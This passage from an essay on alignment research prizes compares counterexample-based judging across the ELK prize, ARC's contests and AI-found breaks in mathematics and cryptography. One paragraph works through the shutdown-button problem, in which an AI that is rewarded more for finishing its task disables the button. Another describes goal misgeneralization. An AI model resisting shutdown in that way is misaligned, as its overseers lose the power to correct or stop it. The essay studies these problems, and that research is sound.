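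|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

LessWrong also lists a total of $50,000, but the rounds add up to $60,000. The organisers thought the prize's lack of prestige and the time needed to run it had held it back.

A counterexample rule would have suited some of these entries and made no sense for others, and the third round had one winner of each kind. One entry proposed whitelisting, which aims to prevent harmful side effects by letting an AI cause only approved kinds of change. Abram Demski then suggested that its most serious failure was "clinginess", where the AI also tries to stop everyone else from changing things. The author found a reply after about five hours of work and wrote it up as a second piece, so the two had in effect played a round of the builder-breaker game.

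The other winner was a research agenda of mathematical questions about learning that its author thought alignment researchers should answer. A critic could say that these were the wrong questions, but couldn't describe a situation in which the agenda produces a bad reporter, because an agenda doesn't produce reporters.

In 2023, a group called ALTER offered a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to that agenda's mathematical theory. The organiser would choose three finalists, and four judges would each score them from 0 to 4. The winner needed at least 12 points out of 16. An entry could therefore win with full marks from three judges and zero from the fourth, whereas under ARC's rule one valid counterexample that is already on the list is enough to rule out an entry.

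A rule like ARC's could have helped the judges with part of their job, because a counterexample can refute a false theorem. But they mostly had to decide whether true theorems were important, and a counterexample can't distinguish a breakthrough from a correct but trivial result.

The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, would have been a better candidate. They offered money for work on two specific problems and used a panel of judges. One was corrigibility, or how to build an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. Suppose an AI expects 10 points for finishing its task and 5 for shutting down when someone presses a button. It does better by disabling the button. If shutting down is worth 15 points, it does better by pressing the button itself. If the two are worth the same, it has no reason to interfere with the button or to repair it.

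Researchers knew about all these failures before the contest. The organisers could have published them as a starting list, required a precise design, and paid for any entry that needed a new counterexample to refute it. Entrants could probably still have avoided the listed failures by adding parts to their designs, as some did for ELK, but they would at least have known which failures they had to avoid.

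The other problem was goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In a well-known example, researchers trained an agent on a game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. For this problem, a breaker can test for a possible failure as well as describe it, by training a model with the proposed method, changing the setting, and watching what the model does.

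### What ARC chose for its later prizes

In 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two matrix problems. Both involved filling in the missing entries of a matrix *M* so that *v*ᵀ*Mv* is at least zero for every vector *v*. An entrant could win with a fast enough algorithm or with a proof, under some accepted assumption, that none exists.

A counterexample to a particular way of filling in the entries is a single vector, which anyone can check by multiplication. For a two-by-two matrix with 1s on the diagonal and the same missing number *x* in the other two places, the vector (1, −1) gives 2 − 2*x*. Filling in *x* = 2 gives −2, so that choice fails.

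Nobody solved either problem. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three partial awards of $500 each, for a related problem, an analysis and a reduction to another known calculation. ARC mainly concluded that the problems were hard and that it probably wasn't overlooking a simple solution.

ARC also weakened its goal. It had wanted a method whose estimates would be non-negative in every direction *v* at once. It now asks only that the estimate be non-negative in a particular direction once someone supplies a proof for that direction. Until then, ARC can say only that it doesn't know of a direction in which the completed matrix fails. This is close to the standard for an ELK prize, since the matrix has to handle the directions people have raised so far, and it changes when they raise another.

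In 2026 ARC moved to a contest that scores entries against a reference answer. Contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge receive the weights of a randomly generated neural network and must estimate its average output over random inputs with limited computation. The organisers get the reference answer by running the network on a very large number of inputs. According to AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, an entry's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, down to a minimum share, and lower scores are better.

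ARC explained that its research had advanced enough for people to make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined number. It described its earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda." So ARC dropped the counterexample rule because it had found a question it could score, not because the rule had failed. A counterexample rule is mainly useful before researchers have found such a question.

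The score also caused problems. ARC wanted methods that work from a network's structure, but the best ones in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced a wider and shallower network, which would make the structural methods more competitive. It also banned many ways to do computation that the official counter wouldn't record.

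Of the $100,000 in prizes for the second phase, ARC awards $80,000 on scores alone and uses its judgment to award the other $20,000 to the method that most improves its understanding. ARC plans to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for new structural ideas that made a large difference (*Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, 2026). A sampling method with carefully tuned constants could therefore get the highest score without winning the $20,000 prize.

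### Where a counterexample proves little

Even a narrow, precise forecast can be impossible to refute before the outcome is known. If someone gives an 80% chance that a law will pass, a critic can describe a world where it doesn't, but the forecaster has already allowed 20% for such worlds. The organisers have to wait for the outcome and then score the forecast. Under one common rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the law passes and 0 if it fails. The penalty here would be 0.04 if the law passes and 0.64 if it fails.

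A worst-case standard would reject every strategy essay, because any plan for governing AI will fail in some possible world. Readers instead need to know which plan is better. OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, thinks policy work is probably a poor fit for prizes of any kind, because judging an idea can be harder than coming up with it. In the ELK contest, by contrast, breaking a proposal was usually easier than coming up with one. A critic can still find a counterexample to a particular step in a strategy essay, such as a claim that no company would ever accept a certain rule.

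Surveys of a field go wrong by omitting or misreporting things, which a correction can fix. The counterexample test may be least suited to work that defines a problem. The report by Christiano and colleagues proposed many strategies and gave counterexamples to them, so it would have had trouble winning under the rule it led to. It was valuable because it let other people work on ELK. ARC could reward that kind of work only at its discretion.

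The table applies the six conditions to all these cases.

| Contest or type of work | Narrow problem | Precise entries | Agreed kind of break | Starting list | Breaks cheaper than proposals | People able to find breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prize | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Yes, the judges |
| NIST's post-quantum competition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Known attacks, but no fixed list | Often, though some took years | Yes, mostly outsiders |
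| AI Alignment Prize | No | Some | No | No | For some entries | For some entries |
| AI Alignment Awards, corrigibility | Yes | If the rules required it | Probably | Available from earlier work | Probably | Yes |
| ALTER prize | Partly | Yes | Only for false theorems | No | Not always | Yes |
| ARC's matrix problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Usually | Yes |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge | Yes | Yes, as working code | Replaced by measured error | Not needed | Yes, a program does the scoring | Not needed |
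| Forecasts | Often | Yes | No | No | No, people have to wait | No |
| Strategy essays and surveys | Rarely | Rarely | No | No | Rarely decisive | For some claims |

### When AI makes both sides cheap

In 2022, people had to write both the proposals and the counterexamples. By 2026, AI systems could do much of this work in mathematics and cryptography. The time people then spend checking depends on the kind of counterexample the AI finds.

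The easiest recent case to check was the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which concerned functions built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function can be reversed. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in July 2026.

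The counterexample is a function in three dimensions. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends several points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that it fits into one social media post and that other mathematicians could easily verify it. They only had to calculate the determinant and evaluate the function at those points.

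Deciding who deserved the credit could have been harder. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, an OpenAI researcher said that one of the company's internal models had found essentially the same counterexample. A contest that paid for new counterexamples would have needed a rule for who gets the prize when two parties find the same one.

Another AI-found counterexample took more work to check. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a plane. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this with an infinite family of better arrangements, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues then published a shorter, human-verified version and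 traced its crucial ideas to earlier work by others. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, describes the result as correct but a challenge to how mathematicians check proofs and credit ideas.

Cryptography had its own case that July. NIST (2026) had recently advanced nine signature schemes, including HAWK, to the third round of a newer competition. HAWK's designers include researchers at Leiden, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview.

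The attack roughly halves the block size, which sets how hard the attacker's main calculation is. The work grows more or less exponentially with the block size, so a calculation that took 2¹⁴⁰ steps might now take about 2⁷⁰ (the figures are invented). *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) also reports that the model recovered working signing keys from two challenge public keys for HAWK-256, one version of the scheme, in a few hours on one server. A separate team had used GPT-5.6 to attack the scheme by another route.

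HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Qtonic Quantum (2026) puts the time from public announcement to withdrawal at about 17 hours, but researchers had already spent weeks validating the model's findings, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). If it takes weeks to check an attack that people can run, checking could be a serious bottleneck for attacks that can't be run.

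HAWK was not a lucky exception. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) presents a benchmark of 191 tasks, drawn mainly from four NIST competitions. Five leading models broke 65% to 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks, and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical attacks. Their discoveries included an error in the published security proof of KINDI, one of the 69 submissions of 2017.

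An ELK contest held now would probably receive far more entries and far more attempts to break them. Suppose AI systems wrote 2,000 proposals and five possible counterexamples to each. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each counterexample, the 10,000 judgments would take about 1,667 hours, or 42 working weeks. Ten minutes is optimistic, given how long ARC and P spent on one proposal. The judge would have to decide whether each counterexample described a possible situation, whether training would really produce the bad reporter, and whether the idea was already on the list in different words.

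OscarD suggests that future AI systems could also evaluate prize entries, saving experts' time. Using them to spot repeats and obvious contradictions seems fairly safe. Letting a model decide the hard cases would be riskier, because the organisers would be trusting answers they couldn't check, which is the problem the contest is about.

Counterexamples that are easy to produce would also help organisers. They could have AI systems attack the obvious strategies before the contest opened, and publish a much longer list of counterexamples. Entrants could use AI to revise their proposals until they handled every case on that list, so the organisers might keep some counterexamples secret, much as AIcrowd ranks its finalists on networks they have never seen. Entrants could then no longer check for themselves whether they had qualified.

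ARC's 2026 guidelines require contestants to do some of the checking themselves. Contestants can use language models as much as they like, but they have to disclose it and label any explanation they haven't validated. If ARC notices dubious claims without such a label, it may skip the entry. A contest that paid for counterexamples could require the same of the people who submit them.
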